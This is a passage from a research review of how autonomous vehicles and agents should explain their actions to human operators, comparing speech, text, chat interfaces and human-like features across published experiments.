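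The trust result also conflicts with one of those assumptions. According to the method section, voice should raise trust without necessarily making the model more accurate, an effect described there as modest over-trust. If a model is right 80% of the time and a reader's trust is also 0.80, the error is zero. If voice raises trust to 0.90, the error grows to 0.10. Extra trust reduces the error only when people trusted the model too little to begin with.

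The framework is still useful for planning an experiment because it separates what people retain, how hard they work and how well their trust matches the machine's reliability. A format could do well on one of these and badly on another. An experimenter could measure all three with real operators.

### "Verbal" feedback in a nuclear control room

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments in Norway with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators dealt with two types of malfunction in the automation. One interface gave them explicit graphical and verbal feedback on what the automation was doing. With the other, they had to infer this from the plant's other displays.

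In the first experiment, the explicit feedback had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the experiment revealed changes that the design needed. The second experiment found a clear effect. The feedback combined graphics and words, so neither experiment shows which of them helped.

"Verbal" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either spoken or made of words. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for alarm Handling*, compare printed and spoken alarms for control rooms and call both verbal. Britt and colleagues contrast verbal feedback with graphical feedback, which fits either meaning. Citing these experiments as evidence that automation should talk to its operators would therefore be a mistake.

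The Norwegian research is more informative about what the words should contain. The second of Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments, also with licensed nuclear operators, compared kinds of verbal message. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, operators reported better situation awareness when the messages gave both the failed equipment and the reason than when they gave only the failure or there were no messages. In the first experiment, the messages never gave a reason, and the operators' ratings did not improve.

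These were self-ratings on the SART questionnaire, which may measure confidence more than awareness. They also may not be independent of the 2002 results, because the two papers could describe some of the same experiments. Still, the pattern suggests that a designer should decide what reason to give before choosing how to present it. For example, "Vehicle 2 has left the east road" gives no reason for the move, whether the operator reads it or hears it.

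### Passengers and drivers in automated cars

A passenger in a fully automated car does not need to act on an explanation. In *Increasing the User Experience in Autonomous Driving through different Feedback Modalities*, Schneider, Ghellal and colleagues (2021) gave 22 people simulated shuttle rides in virtual reality. The shuttle dealt with a construction site, a dog running into the road and two dangerous overtaking manoeuvres by oncoming cars. Each passenger experienced all four events with every type of feedback, in a balanced order.

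Passengers rated each type of feedback on a user experience questionnaire. Scores above 0.8 count as positive and scores below −0.8 as negative. Practical quality covers whether the feedback was useful and clear, and enjoyment covers whether it was interesting or pleasant.

| Feedback | What the passenger received | Practical quality | Enjoyment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the shuttle's movements | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.07 |
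| Light | Bars that changed colour on the side of the hazard | 2.05 | 0.63 | 1.34 |
| Sound | Chimes or warning beeps | 1.19 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| Visualisation | A miniature scene with detected objects and the route | 1.15 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Text | A short reason, such as "construction site" | 0.85 | −0.41 | 0.22 |
| Vibration | Three long or six short pulses in the seat | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Only the light and the visualisation scored significantly higher than no feedback. Text had the lowest overall score of the five types, even though it was the one designed to give a reason. Six passengers called it redundant, presumably because they could see the construction site. Six also said it took too long to read and process, although no message was longer than two words.

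The experiment measured only passengers' experience and did not test their understanding, so the results don't show that they understood the shuttle best through lights. The lights showed that the shuttle had detected something and whether it would brake, which mostly concerns level 1. When passengers thought aloud about the feedback, six said the visualisation did not show what the shuttle intended to do, and three wanted text added to it. For events the shuttle could predict, the combinations passengers wanted were light with visualisation and visualisation with text.

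Drivers who may have to brake or steer are in a different position. Schneider and colleagues based their text messages on an experiment published in 2014 by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, in which a simulated car braked by itself while a person was driving. The car announced what it was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead") or both. Drivers performed poorly when they heard only the action and better when they heard only the reason, which they also preferred. They drove most safely when they heard both, but hearing both gave them more negative feelings.

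Short reasons helped the drivers but did little for the passengers. Their roles may explain this, since a driver can use "Obstacle ahead" to prepare for what comes next. But we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the role, because the drivers heard their messages while the passengers read theirs, and one experiment measured driving while the other measured enjoyment and usefulness.

Neither experiment compared speech with text. According to Robbemond and colleagues, Cao's 2010 overview of in-car information found that using several channels improved driving and performance on other tasks, shortened reactions and lowered mental load. That supports giving a driver a short spoken reason along with a visual cue. But ten of Schneider's 22 passengers said the chimes could become annoying over time, and a passenger who finds repeated sounds irritating may reasonably want only the visual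 cue.

An agent can also use augmented reality to draw its reason over the real scene. A windscreen could outline the dog that made the car brake, so the driver would not have to match a miniature dog on a display to the one on the road. Schneider's shuttle used a separate display, so its results don't test this. The closest evidence comes from the telepresence experiment, where people felt they understood the drawn path but did not drive measurably better with it. An overlay also works only for reasons in view, so it could mark a flood in front of Vehicle 2's camera but not one beyond the next bend.

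The same trade-offs appear in heavier vehicles. *Facilitating Collaboration between Humans and Unmanned Heavy Vehicles*, an exploratory study of people who work with self-driving machines, reports that natural speech could increase trust in automated forklifts, but that extensive voice use could disturb people during rock loading. These are design suggestions, not measurements of how well people worked.

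### Matching the format to the reason

Text suits longer explanations better, but speech can work for more than a few words under the right conditions. The explanations in the credibility experiment were about 55 words long, or 18 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, and people who heard them did at least as well as people who read them. The verdict came first, so listeners could forget the article counts and still follow the advice. Participants also weren't watching a video or driving at the same time. If Vehicle 2 has to speak to a busy operator for 18 seconds, it should say "Water too deep" first.

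Extra words take effort to read even when the operator has plenty of time. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot reported, "I see an obstacle on the left, so I will turn right". Adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision did not improve people's situation awareness, probably because they had already guessed this. An explanation is useful when it gives operators information they could not work out from the action and the map.

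Pictures are better than words for explaining spatial reasons. If the agent says that water covers the east road from the culvert to the second gate, the operator has to find both places. Shading the flooded stretch shows them at once, and also shows whether another vehicle's route crosses the water. This recommendation is based mainly on the research on learning and on the drawn path, because none of the comparisons of charts, text and speech used a spatial reason. It doesn't extend to graphics such as a bar for "one chance in five", which gives the operator another thing to interpret when the words are already clear.

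Text is also better for reasons that the operator needs to look at more than once. Suppose the north track is dry but 400 metres longer than the east road, delays arrival by six minutes and carries a one-in-five risk of having to turn back. To judge that choice, the operator has to compare several numbers, perhaps with a break to mark a leak, and text, unlike speech, is still there after the break.

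People may also need to reread an agent's reasons after the shift. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) argues that automation in nuclear plants must be traceable, so that plant owners and regulators can find out how and why it failed. A spoken reason leaves no trace unless the system records it. If Vehicle 2 gets stuck on the north track, an investigator will want the depth reading, the time of the measurement and the limit the vehicle applied, but the message "Water too deep" includes none of these.

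| Reason for Vehicle 2's action | Suitable format | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The water is too deep | Speech | It is short, and the operator can keep watching the video |
| The flood blocks the road between two junctions | Shaded map with a short label | The reason depends on location |
| The north track is longer but less risky | Text | The operator has to compare several facts |
| The vehicle rejected three routes, each for a different reason | Text beside each route on the map | The reasons are spatial and the operator may return to them |

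The first row depends most on untested assumptions. The observers of the muttering robot and the people judging credibility had no other task, such as finding leaks. Nuclear operators and drivers had other work, but their experiments did not compare spoken and printed versions of the same reason. Before adding speech to Vehicle 2, the plant should test spoken and printed reasons while operators check real inspection video, and count both the leaks they miss and the bad detours they catch.

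## Does conversation with the agent keep the operator better informed?

A designer who decides in advance what Vehicle 2 will report has to guess what the operator will want to know. If the vehicle reports only that the water is too deep, an operator who doubts the measurement can't find out when the vehicle took it. If it reports everything, the operator has to search for the one fact they need. In a conversation, the operator can ask how old the depth reading is and skip the rest. They can also wait to ask until they have finished checking a pipe joint.

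Asking takes time, though. An operator who types 40 words a minute needs 12 seconds to type "How deep is the water on the road?" and two or three seconds to read a ten-word answer. Together, that is about as long as it takes to read the full 60-word explanation of the detour. Speaking the question takes only about three seconds, if the system recognizes the words.

The operator also has to realize there is something to ask. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, describe a 2003 experiment by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area. The robot and the person could question each other. Most people answered the robot, but nobody asked it anything. They thought they could tell its state from its behaviour, but their explanations showed that they misunderstood how it worked. Similarly, an operator who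 wrongly assumes that Vehicle 2 measured the water today has no reason to ask for the date.

### A chat window for underwater vehicles

Underwater vehicles often have to change their plans without consulting anyone, because sound signals through water carry little data. MIRIAM is a chat program that answers operators' questions about such vehicles. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added it to SeeTrack, a commercial display with a map and a status table. Operators could type questions about a vehicle's position, faults, progress or expected return. MIRIAM also posted alerts unprompted, such as low-battery warnings. It interpreted questions with hand-written rules and answered them by filling in templates.

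Sixteen employees of SeeTrack's manufacturer, all of whom had worked on developing it, watched a recording of a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the live chat beside it. The experimenter paused the mission at set times and asked eight questions in all. Some were about the vehicle's current state, and others were about the mission's progress or what would happen next, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85.2% correctly, or just under seven of the eight. Individual scores ranged from five to eight.

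After each answer, participants named their source. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, and used both for some answers. Even people who had helped build the original display relied more on the chat. Participants who used the chat more also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for one aspect of cognitive style.

Robb and colleagues present this as evidence that chat can improve situation awareness over graphics alone, but no participant used the graphics alone, so there is nothing to compare the average of 85.2% with. People who were already following the mission closely may also have made better use of the chat. With only 16 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

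The test may also have favoured the chat. One of the experimenter's questions was "What is the total mission progress?", which a participant could type into MIRIAM almost word for word. The paper does not describe blanking the screens during the pauses, which the standard SAGAT method requires, so the scores may partly reflect how easily people could look up an answer. Being able to look up answers is useful, but a real operator has to work out alone which fact to look for, and here the experimenter had already told the participants.

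### Who used the chat, and where it failed

Robb and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure cognitive style, a person's preferred way of taking in and thinking about information. It covered preferences for detailed pictures, for diagrams and spatial relations, and for words. Only the preference for diagrams and spatial relations was significantly correlated with how people did, and those who scored higher on it used the chat less (a correlation of −0.56) and knew less about the mission (−0.51).

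Robb and colleagues conclude that chat supports awareness whatever the operator's cognitive style. They adjusted the correlation for the average influence of spatial preference, but this does not test whether chat helps spatial thinkers as much as other people. A preference for words did not predict scores or use of the chat, so the experiment also gives no reason to reserve chat for people with that preference.

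MIRIAM responded appropriately to 78.8% of what people typed, or 86.4% when misspellings and questions outside its subject were excluded. Most of the remaining failures came from wording that its rules did not cover, and one participant found it hard to think of another way to phrase a question. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was and got no explanation. Half of the participants praised how easily or quickly they could get information, while two thought there was sometimes too much of it. The eightfold speed may explain part of that complaint, because it made updates arrive eight times as often.

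People typed to MIRIAM and read its replies, so the chat and the map both relied on sight, although Robb and colleagues call the interface multimodal. The results therefore don't show that talking to Vehicle 2 would help an operator who is watching inspection video.

Later versions of MIRIAM could speak and listen. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes one that let operators ask why a vehicle had acted as it did. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) reports an experiment in which such explanations marginally improved people's understanding of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. People rated their own understanding before and after each explanation, so the gain could partly be in confidence. For *Exploring Interaction with Remote Autonomous Systems* (2019), the group also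 interviewed and observed twelve marine scientists and engineers using a prototype. That paper offers nine design recommendations but does not test whether conversation improves awareness.

### Spoken messages without conversation

In *Can we talk?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021) tested an agent that could talk but not listen, as a step towards automated control of unmanned aircraft. Twenty-four staff and students at Coventry University cleared coloured squares from a radar-like screen before the squares collided or reached the centre. The agent, a simulated teammate, warned them of danger, and for some groups it also gave advice or reported its own actions.

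Each person completed three ten-minute trials in varying order, one with no messages, one with text messages and one with messages in a synthetic voice. The text and the voice used the same sentences, and each printed sentence disappeared after the time it would have taken to speak. This makes the comparison unusually well controlled, but it removes text's usual advantage of staying on the screen.

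People cleared 13.74 targets a minute with spoken messages and 13.25 without messages, a statistically significant gain of about 4%. The rate with text messages fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Bogg and colleagues conclude that how the information was delivered mattered as well as the information itself, but the overall performance results do not establish this. Like Ezeagba's tests, their analysis overstates certainty, because it treats each minute as a separate observation and so counts 240 data points from 24 people.

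The effect of messages varied with the division of work. In the group that chose targets for the agent to clear, text significantly improved performance but voice did not. In the group whose job was most like the plant operator's, where the agent did everything and people could step in, messages made no significant difference because people mostly left the agent alone.

Bogg and colleagues also measured situation awareness with SAGAT. People left 70% of the questions blank and got only 28% of the rest right, for an average score of about 8%, so the researchers set these results aside. They suggest that the better performance indirectly indicates better awareness, but people can also perform better by working faster or following advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether the voice kept anyone better informed.

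The clearest effect was on perceived teamwork, which people rated 19.0 on average with the voice, 14.2 with text and 14.6 with no messages. Of the 24 people, 20 preferred the voice. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. The experiment used only one synthetic voice, so it can't show whether the quality of the voice mattered.

A voice that feels like a teammate may also be more persuasive. In one group of six, the agent sometimes advised people to pursue high-scoring targets instead of the most dangerous ones. They followed this riskier advice 53% of the time when they read it and 75% when they heard it. The agent gave this advice only when all the targets were well clear of the centre, so following it was not necessarily a mistake. But if Vehicle 2 proposes the soft north track aloud and the operator quickly agrees, they may not have weighed the risk.

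### Letting people ask, and letting the robot reply

One experiment came closer to testing the value of asking questions. Teams of three searched a virtual desert for targets and herded them into a containment area. A hidden person played an artificial intelligence and told the teams over a voice link what was on its map. In one condition this person could hear the teams' questions, and in the other the person decided what to report from the map alone. The teams liked the responsive version significantly more but performed no better with it. The experiment measured performance, so people might still have understood more when they could ask questions.

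Wright and colleagues tested the agent's reply to its operator. Thirty-two young adults in Florida watched a simulated street to identify passing people and vehicles while a simulated robot searched a building. When a person appeared, the robot asked on screen whether its description of them was right. Participants confirmed the description or chose a correction from a list.

For 15 participants, the exchange ended there, which the experimenters called directive communication. For the other 17, the robot then reported whether it agreed with the answer, which they called non-directive. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was largely about who communicated last, although the labels suggest a difference in tone. Every participant worked in both light and heavy traffic.

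The agent's replies had no significant effect on situation awareness or trust. In heavy traffic, participants who received replies took 6.0 seconds to identify dangerous people, and the others took 4.0 seconds. Those who received replies also correctly identified a smaller share of all the people who appeared (58.8% against 73.0%), but this difference was not statistically significant. Their blinks lasted longer, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher workload, but the two groups' overall workload ratings were almost equal.

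This is probably because people had to keep checking the message window for the robot's reply. The reply was also of little use, because nothing participants told the robot changed what happened in the simulation. With so many measures, some differences could have arisen by chance. Still, the results are a reason to have Vehicle 2 reply only when it disagrees with the operator or needs something from them.

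### What each comparison isolates

"Conversation" can combine spoken delivery, the ability to ask and extra information. The table shows which of these differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bogg and colleagues: no messages or text | Extra information | No speech and no chance to ask |
| Bogg and colleagues: text or voice | Spoken delivery | The sentences and how long they last |
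| Desert search: agent can or can't hear questions | Ability to ask, and the information people get as a result | Spoken delivery |
| Wright and colleagues: robot does or doesn't reply | Extra information after an answer | Screen messages and a fixed choice of answers |
| Robb and colleagues: people who used chat more or less | Use of the chat, as each person chose | The mission and the displays |

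None of these comparisons completely isolates the effect of being able to ask questions, because people who ask usually end up with different information. An experimenter could pair participants so that one questions Vehicle 2 freely and the other receives the same answers at the same moments without being able to ask. If the first person understood more, the benefit would come from choosing the information, since both had received the same facts. Running the experiment once with text and once with speech would then separate the effect of asking from the effect of listening.

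### When the agent misreads the operator

Conversation also lets the operator give the agent information, for example that a crew has pumped the east road dry. Because the agent may misunderstand, a common safeguard is for it to restate the message and ask the operator to approve it. This works only if the operator reads the restatement carefully.

Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017) tested this safeguard in *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, using a simulated intelligence-gathering task. The study's poster lists 161 participants and 36 questions, which participants answered by visiting physical locations and reporting their findings in ordinary language. A working conversational agent translated each report into a more regular language that both people and computers could read, and the participant accepted or rejected the translation.

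The agent was right 92% of the time, but users approved some of its mistakes. Zaroukian and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They think the agent's usually good performance encouraged this. At that error rate, an operator who sent 50 messages in a shift would have to catch about four misreadings.

Approved reports went into a shared database that supplied a dashboard, so the dashboard could show users a misreading as established fact. If Vehicle 2 recorded "crew on east road" instead of "east road dry", the operator might later send another vehicle the long way round to avoid a crew that had already left. Showing the change on the map before the operator approves it could make the error easier to spot, since a road still shaded blue clearly contradicts the message.

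### Dialogue through language models

Language models can interpret many phrasings that MIRIAM's hand-written rules would miss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to use these models for dialogue with robots and drones, but they provide little evidence on whether operators become better informed. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) notes that the developers of one earlier system, which let operators talk to a drone team through language models, had not tested it on people.

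In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional drone or robot experience watched recorded clips of drones carrying out tasks and preferred the new language-model system to two alternatives. Their preference was weaker for complex tasks, where the model's delays were most noticeable. The result concerns preference only, because watching clips does not test whether someone can follow a mission while supervising it.

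*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared language-model dialogue with scripted dialogue for a robot that gave people spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Participants followed the instructions and did not supervise the robot. Usability did not differ significantly overall, but participants reported more confidence with the language model (5.6 against 4.4). They described its responses as clear, though some complained of long delays and inappropriate answers. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in mental load.

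The experiment in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) is the closest of these to the plant operator's job. Its seven participants used a simulated drone to assess casualties after a disaster, with and without an AI assistant. They rated their mental demand, effort and frustration from 1 to 5, and judged whether the assistant's messages were clear and made coordination more efficient. None of these ratings measures understanding, and seven people are too few to show much about workload either.

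People may also want conversation less as they gain experience. Robb and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have helped MIRIAM. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites research on repeated decision tasks in which natural language could become less appealing as people mastered a graphical interface. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), people who had used a chatbot or a dashboard discussed ways of combining the two, although their tasks did not involve robots.

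A combined design would also make it quicker to ask Vehicle 2 a question. The operator could click the flooded road and choose "How deep?" or "When measured?" instead of typing a sentence. Free conversation would remain for questions the designer did not foresee. Seeing the "When measured?" button would also remind the operator that a depth reading can be out of date.

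## Do human-like voices, faces and manners help the operator?

An agent can answer the same question in different ways. If the plant operator asks when Vehicle 2 measured the water, the screen could print "Depth reading: 09:40", or a warm voice could say, "Good question! I measured it at 9:40, so we should be careful", while a face on the screen frowns. Both replies tell the operator how old the reading is, but the second adds several human-like features, which researchers call anthropomorphic. Experiments often change several of these features together, so it helps to separate them first.

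| Feature | Example from Vehicle 2 | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural voice | A recorded or very lifelike voice | Easier to understand | Suggests that the vehicle understands ordinary speech |
| Face or avatar | Eyes on the screen look towards the north track | Shows where the vehicle will go | Draws the operator's eyes from the video |
| Gesture | The camera mast turns towards the flood | Points out the reason | Misleads if it does not match the words |
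| First-person speech | "I can't cross"; "We should turn north" | Builds a sense of teamwork | Blurs who has to act |
| Politeness | Waits for a pause before asking for approval | Interrupts less | Delays an urgent message |
| Praise | "Good catch" | Encourages the operator | Inflates their view of their own work |

The argument for human-like features is that they draw on skills people already have. Most people can tell from someone's eyes, without training, what that person is about to pick up. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University showed that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers they know to be machines. An operator might therefore read a human-like agent's intentions more easily and cooperate with it more willingly.

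Human-like features can also suggest abilities the agent lacks. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who rode in self-driving cars with human names, genders and voices rated the cars' mental abilities higher than people whose cars drove the same way but lacked these features. The paper also describes a study by David Large and colleagues, in which passengers enjoyed a human-like conversational agent more than voice commands or a touch screen and felt more in control with it. But they said they could not predict its intentions well enough to be sure they were in control, and agent transparency is supposed to make intentions easier to predict.

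### Do people help a talking robot more than a beeping one?

By 2016, researchers were citing two findings about voices as reasons to study human-like feedback. One was that people helped a robot less when it used tones than when it had a human or synthetic voice. *Robots' Auditory Cues Are Subject To Anthropomorphism* (Sims, Chin and colleagues, 2009) reports the original experiment. People viewed a robot that responded with human speech, synthetic speech or sounds alone, and the experimenters compared how many commands they gave it.

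Sims and colleagues summarize their results by number of commands, and the robot with the synthetic voice received the most. This does not measure whether the voice helped the operator. Someone may give a robot many commands because they enjoy working with it, or because it keeps getting things wrong. If the operator sends Vehicle 2 twenty commands in a shift where five would have been enough, the vehicle's voice has not made the work easier.

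The human voice did not draw the most commands, which also counts against a simple preference for human-likeness. A synthetic voice may have suited a robot better, or made people think of it as a machine that takes orders. The experiment suggests that a robot's sounds change how people treat it, but it does not show that spoken feedback makes an operator more effective than tones do.

### Does mixing human and synthetic speech hurt performance?

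The second finding was that mixing human and synthetic speech made people do worse while thinking they had done better. In *Shall we mix synthetic speech and human speech?*, Gong and Lai (2001) had 24 people manage email and calendar tasks with a working speech interface. One group heard a recorded human voice read the fixed prompts and a synthetic voice read the changing content, such as the emails. The other group heard only the synthetic voice.

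People who heard only synthetic speech performed significantly better. Those who heard a mixture of synthetic and human speech rated their own performance higher and had more positive attitudes to the interface. The original paper does report this result, unlike the corresponding one about tones. Gong and Lai (2003), in *To Mix or Not to Mix Synthetic Speech and Human Speech*, also compared people's ratings of their own performance with judges' ratings. The two publications appear to describe the same 24 people, so the second is not a replication.

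Nobody in the experiment heard an interface that used a human voice throughout, so the result is evidence against switching voices but does not show that natural voices are worse than synthetic ones. Gong and Lai attributed the result to inconsistency, since a listener who has adjusted to one voice must adjust again when the other begins. For Vehicle 2, the equivalent would be a recorded human voice saying "New arrival time" and a synthetic voice finishing with "fourteen twenty".

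Another possible explanation was that people had too little practice with synthetic speech. Arrigucci (2006) tested this in *Testing the effect of training with synthetic speech on task performance*. One group did a first task with synthetic speech and another did it with mixed speech, then both used a mixed interface. The groups did not differ significantly in their written answers, how often they replayed messages, how well they thought they had done or how much they liked the synthetic voice. Arrigucci concludes that unfamiliarity is not a major cause of the poorer performance, although one short task may be too little practice to settle the question.

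Designers now have less reason to mix voices, because speech software can read fixed and changing text in the same lifelike voice. But the gap between how well people did and how well they thought they did remains another reason not to choose Vehicle 2's voice by asking operators which one works best.

Some research favours natural voices. In 2002, Mary Reynolds and colleagues found that listeners responded faster to natural speech than to synthetic speech. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Alex Stedmon and colleagues in which people trusted a system more and performed better when it used a human voice. Synthetic speech was harder to understand in 2002 than it is today, so part of the advantage may have come from clarity. A modern synthetic voice can be just as clear without imitating a person.

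A voice can also suit its job without sounding as human as possible. *Sound design for HRI* (2025) describes a case study in which sound designers made an animal-like robot's human-like voice more robotic. The new voice was rated less natural than the original but about as appropriate. The case study did not test whether people understood the robot better. Still, a clear and slightly mechanical voice might remind the operator that Vehicle 2 is a machine without being much less acceptable.

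### A robot with a face on the dashboard

Wang and colleagues varied a robot's human-like features together with its transparency. Thirty people in China drove a simulator with a small physical robot on the dashboard. The robot had a moving head and a face on a screen, and a researcher secretly controlled it. The experiment measured driving, glances at the robot, workload, trust and emotion.

In one task, a friend called the driver, and the robot announced the call and asked whether to answer. For half of the drivers, it first said "Ding ding ding". The researchers treated this as a human-like way to report what the robot had perceived (SAT level 1), because people often imitate sounds. In another task, the driver asked the robot for a joke. For half of the drivers, the robot's facial expressions changed as it listened and replied, while for the others it had only a voice and a fixed shape.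 The table shows the averages for groups of 15.

| Measure | Call, no "ding" | Call, with "ding" | Joke, no expressions | Joke, with expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time looking at the robot | 1.7 s | 3.9 s | 1.7 s | 4.4 s |
| Variation in lane position (lower is steadier) | 0.18 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Pleasure | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Trust | 6.43 out of 7 | 6.48 out of 7 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

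With "Ding ding ding", drivers felt more pleasure but looked at the robot for longer and kept their lane much less steadily. The facial expressions also increased pleasure and looking time, but did not significantly affect lane keeping. No single glance lasted more than two seconds. Neither feature changed trust, which is evidence against the idea that human-likeness always makes people trust a machine more.

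The first comparison is a poor test of human-likeness in general. The phone was already ringing, so the extra words added no information and only lengthened the message. A recorded bell of the same length might have distracted drivers just as much. Drivers also rated the longer message as less usable (6.32 against 6.70 out of 7). The paper reports this difference as significant, but its averages and spreads for two groups of 15 imply a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

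The paper also contradicts itself on workload. Its results section reports a lower workload with "Ding ding ding", but its discussion section states that the words disturbed drivers and increased it. The facial expressions did not significantly change overall workload, although drivers reported less interference and less demand on their hearing. The face may have made it easier to tell when the robot was listening, which is useful just after giving a command.

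Longer looks did no harm when the car was parked. Ten drivers heard a "hello" and saw an animation of the robot drinking hot tea alongside a warning of cold weather. They reported more pleasure than ten drivers who got neither the "hello" nor the animation. The plant operator's situation is closer to that of someone driving, because an operator who looks at a face for four seconds isn't watching the inspection video during that time.

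Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency*, report a similar simulator experiment with nearly the same telephone task and an added speeding task, in which the robot looked afraid and told the driver to slow down. They conclude that drivers need different amounts of information in different tasks. The 30 drivers had the same mix of men and women, average age and spread of ages as those in the 2021 experiment, so they may be the same people and the second paper may not be independent evidence.

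### When a look or a gesture carries information

Human-like movement has a clearer benefit when it shows what the robot is about to do. In 2014, AJung Moon and colleagues had a two-armed robot hand bottles of water to 102 people. When the robot turned its head towards the place where it would hand over the bottle, people reached for the bottle significantly earlier than when it gave no such cue.

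In experiments that Maha Salem and colleagues published from 2011, a humanoid robot told people where to put kitchen items. It used speech alone, speech with matching gestures, or speech with gestures that sometimes contradicted the words. People liked the robot more when it gestured, even when some of the gestures didn't match, but the mismatched gestures made them worse at the task.

Salem's result shows especially clearly that liking and performance can diverge, because the same feature increased liking and reduced performance. Lakhmani's later experiment also found more missed targets with a more likeable robot. A camera mast on Vehicle 2 that always turned towards the obstacle would help an operator who could see the mast. If it moved just to look lively, the operator might search the wrong stretch of road.

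A picture of a person can affect people's choices even when it gives no information about the task. Richard Pak and colleagues (2012) had younger and older adults answer questions about diabetes with no aid, a plain decision aid or one that showed a picture of a person. The picture increased trust mainly among the younger adults, but it affected how much both age groups depended on the advice. Greater dependence is good only if the advice is good, and the picture does not show whether it is.

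### Politeness, praise and "we"

Timing may matter more to politeness than words such as "please". Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller (2004) had people fly a simulated aircraft and diagnose engine faults with the help of an automated adviser. A polite adviser waited and did not interrupt, while a rude one interrupted and pressed people to hurry. The adviser's diagnoses were right 80% of the time for some people and 60% for others.

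People diagnosed faults better with the polite adviser at both levels of reliability. Those with a polite but less reliable adviser did almost as well as those with a rude but more reliable one. This is some of the best evidence that manners affect performance. The benefit probably came largely from fewer interruptions, so a plant could get much of it without polite phrasing by having Vehicle 2 hold non-urgent messages until the operator has marked a leak.

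Politeness also raised trust, even in the adviser that was wrong 40% of the time. Operators might perform better overall but still check such an adviser too little. An experimenter can detect this only by recording what people do when the advice is wrong.

Praise is even less connected to the quality of someone's work. In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 students play a guessing game with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their answers, and others received neutral feedback. Both kinds of praise improved students' mood, their opinion of the computer and their rating of their own performance. If Vehicle 2 says "Good catch" after every approval, the operator may come to feel skilled at judging detours without getting any better at it.

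Praise can improve performance. Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues (2020) taught 96 people a sequence of finger taps, and those praised by robots or on-screen characters improved more by the next day. Because the task was learning a simple movement, the result might justify praise in a training simulator, where an instructor can make sure the operator has earned it, but it is little evidence for praise during a shift.

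In a 2020 experiment by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues, people remotely supervised a ground robot that sent them text messages. The messages varied in how much information they gave and in whether they used "we" statements to suggest that the human and the robot were a team. More information had both benefits and drawbacks. Guznov and colleagues describe the team wording as "ineffective (and potentially detrimental)".

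One possible reason for harm is that "we" can hide who is responsible. "We need to check the north track" leaves the operator unsure whether to look at the map or wait for the vehicle to send a reading. "Vehicle 2 is checking the track. Operator approval needed by 14:05" makes the division of labour explicit, which is the purpose of robot-of-human transparency. "I" is less ambiguous than "we" when one vehicle is talking, but with three the operator also needs to know which one is speaking.

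### What pooled experiments show

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of human-like robots, with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses overall. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. When the researchers analyzed the outcomes separately, they found no positive effect on task performance, perceived safety or empathy.

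The effect also depended on the robot's use, with human-like features consistently helping in social uses, such as companionship, but not in other fields. The average across all 78 studies therefore probably overstates what the plant would gain from a human-like inspection vehicle. The lack of an effect on performance is weaker evidence than it seems, because few studies measured performance and a small average effect can result from gains from informative gaze offsetting losses from distracting chatter.

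Another 2021 meta-analysis, by Markus Blut and colleagues, covered 108 samples and 11,053 people who dealt with service robots, chatbots and similar systems. People were more willing to use systems they saw as more human-like. This matters to a hotel that wants guests to use its robot, but the plant operator already has to use Vehicle 2 and needs to know when to overrule it.

### Trust that outlasts reliability

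In three experiments, Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Participants believed it came from a computer, a human-like avatar or a person. Their trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience.

Resilience helps if a good agent makes a single mistake and the operator would otherwise stop using it, but it is harmful if the agent has become unreliable. For example, Vehicle 2's depth sensor might drift over a month. An operator who thinks of the vehicle as a capable colleague may excuse the first few bad readings, while one who thinks of it as an instrument may send it for repair.

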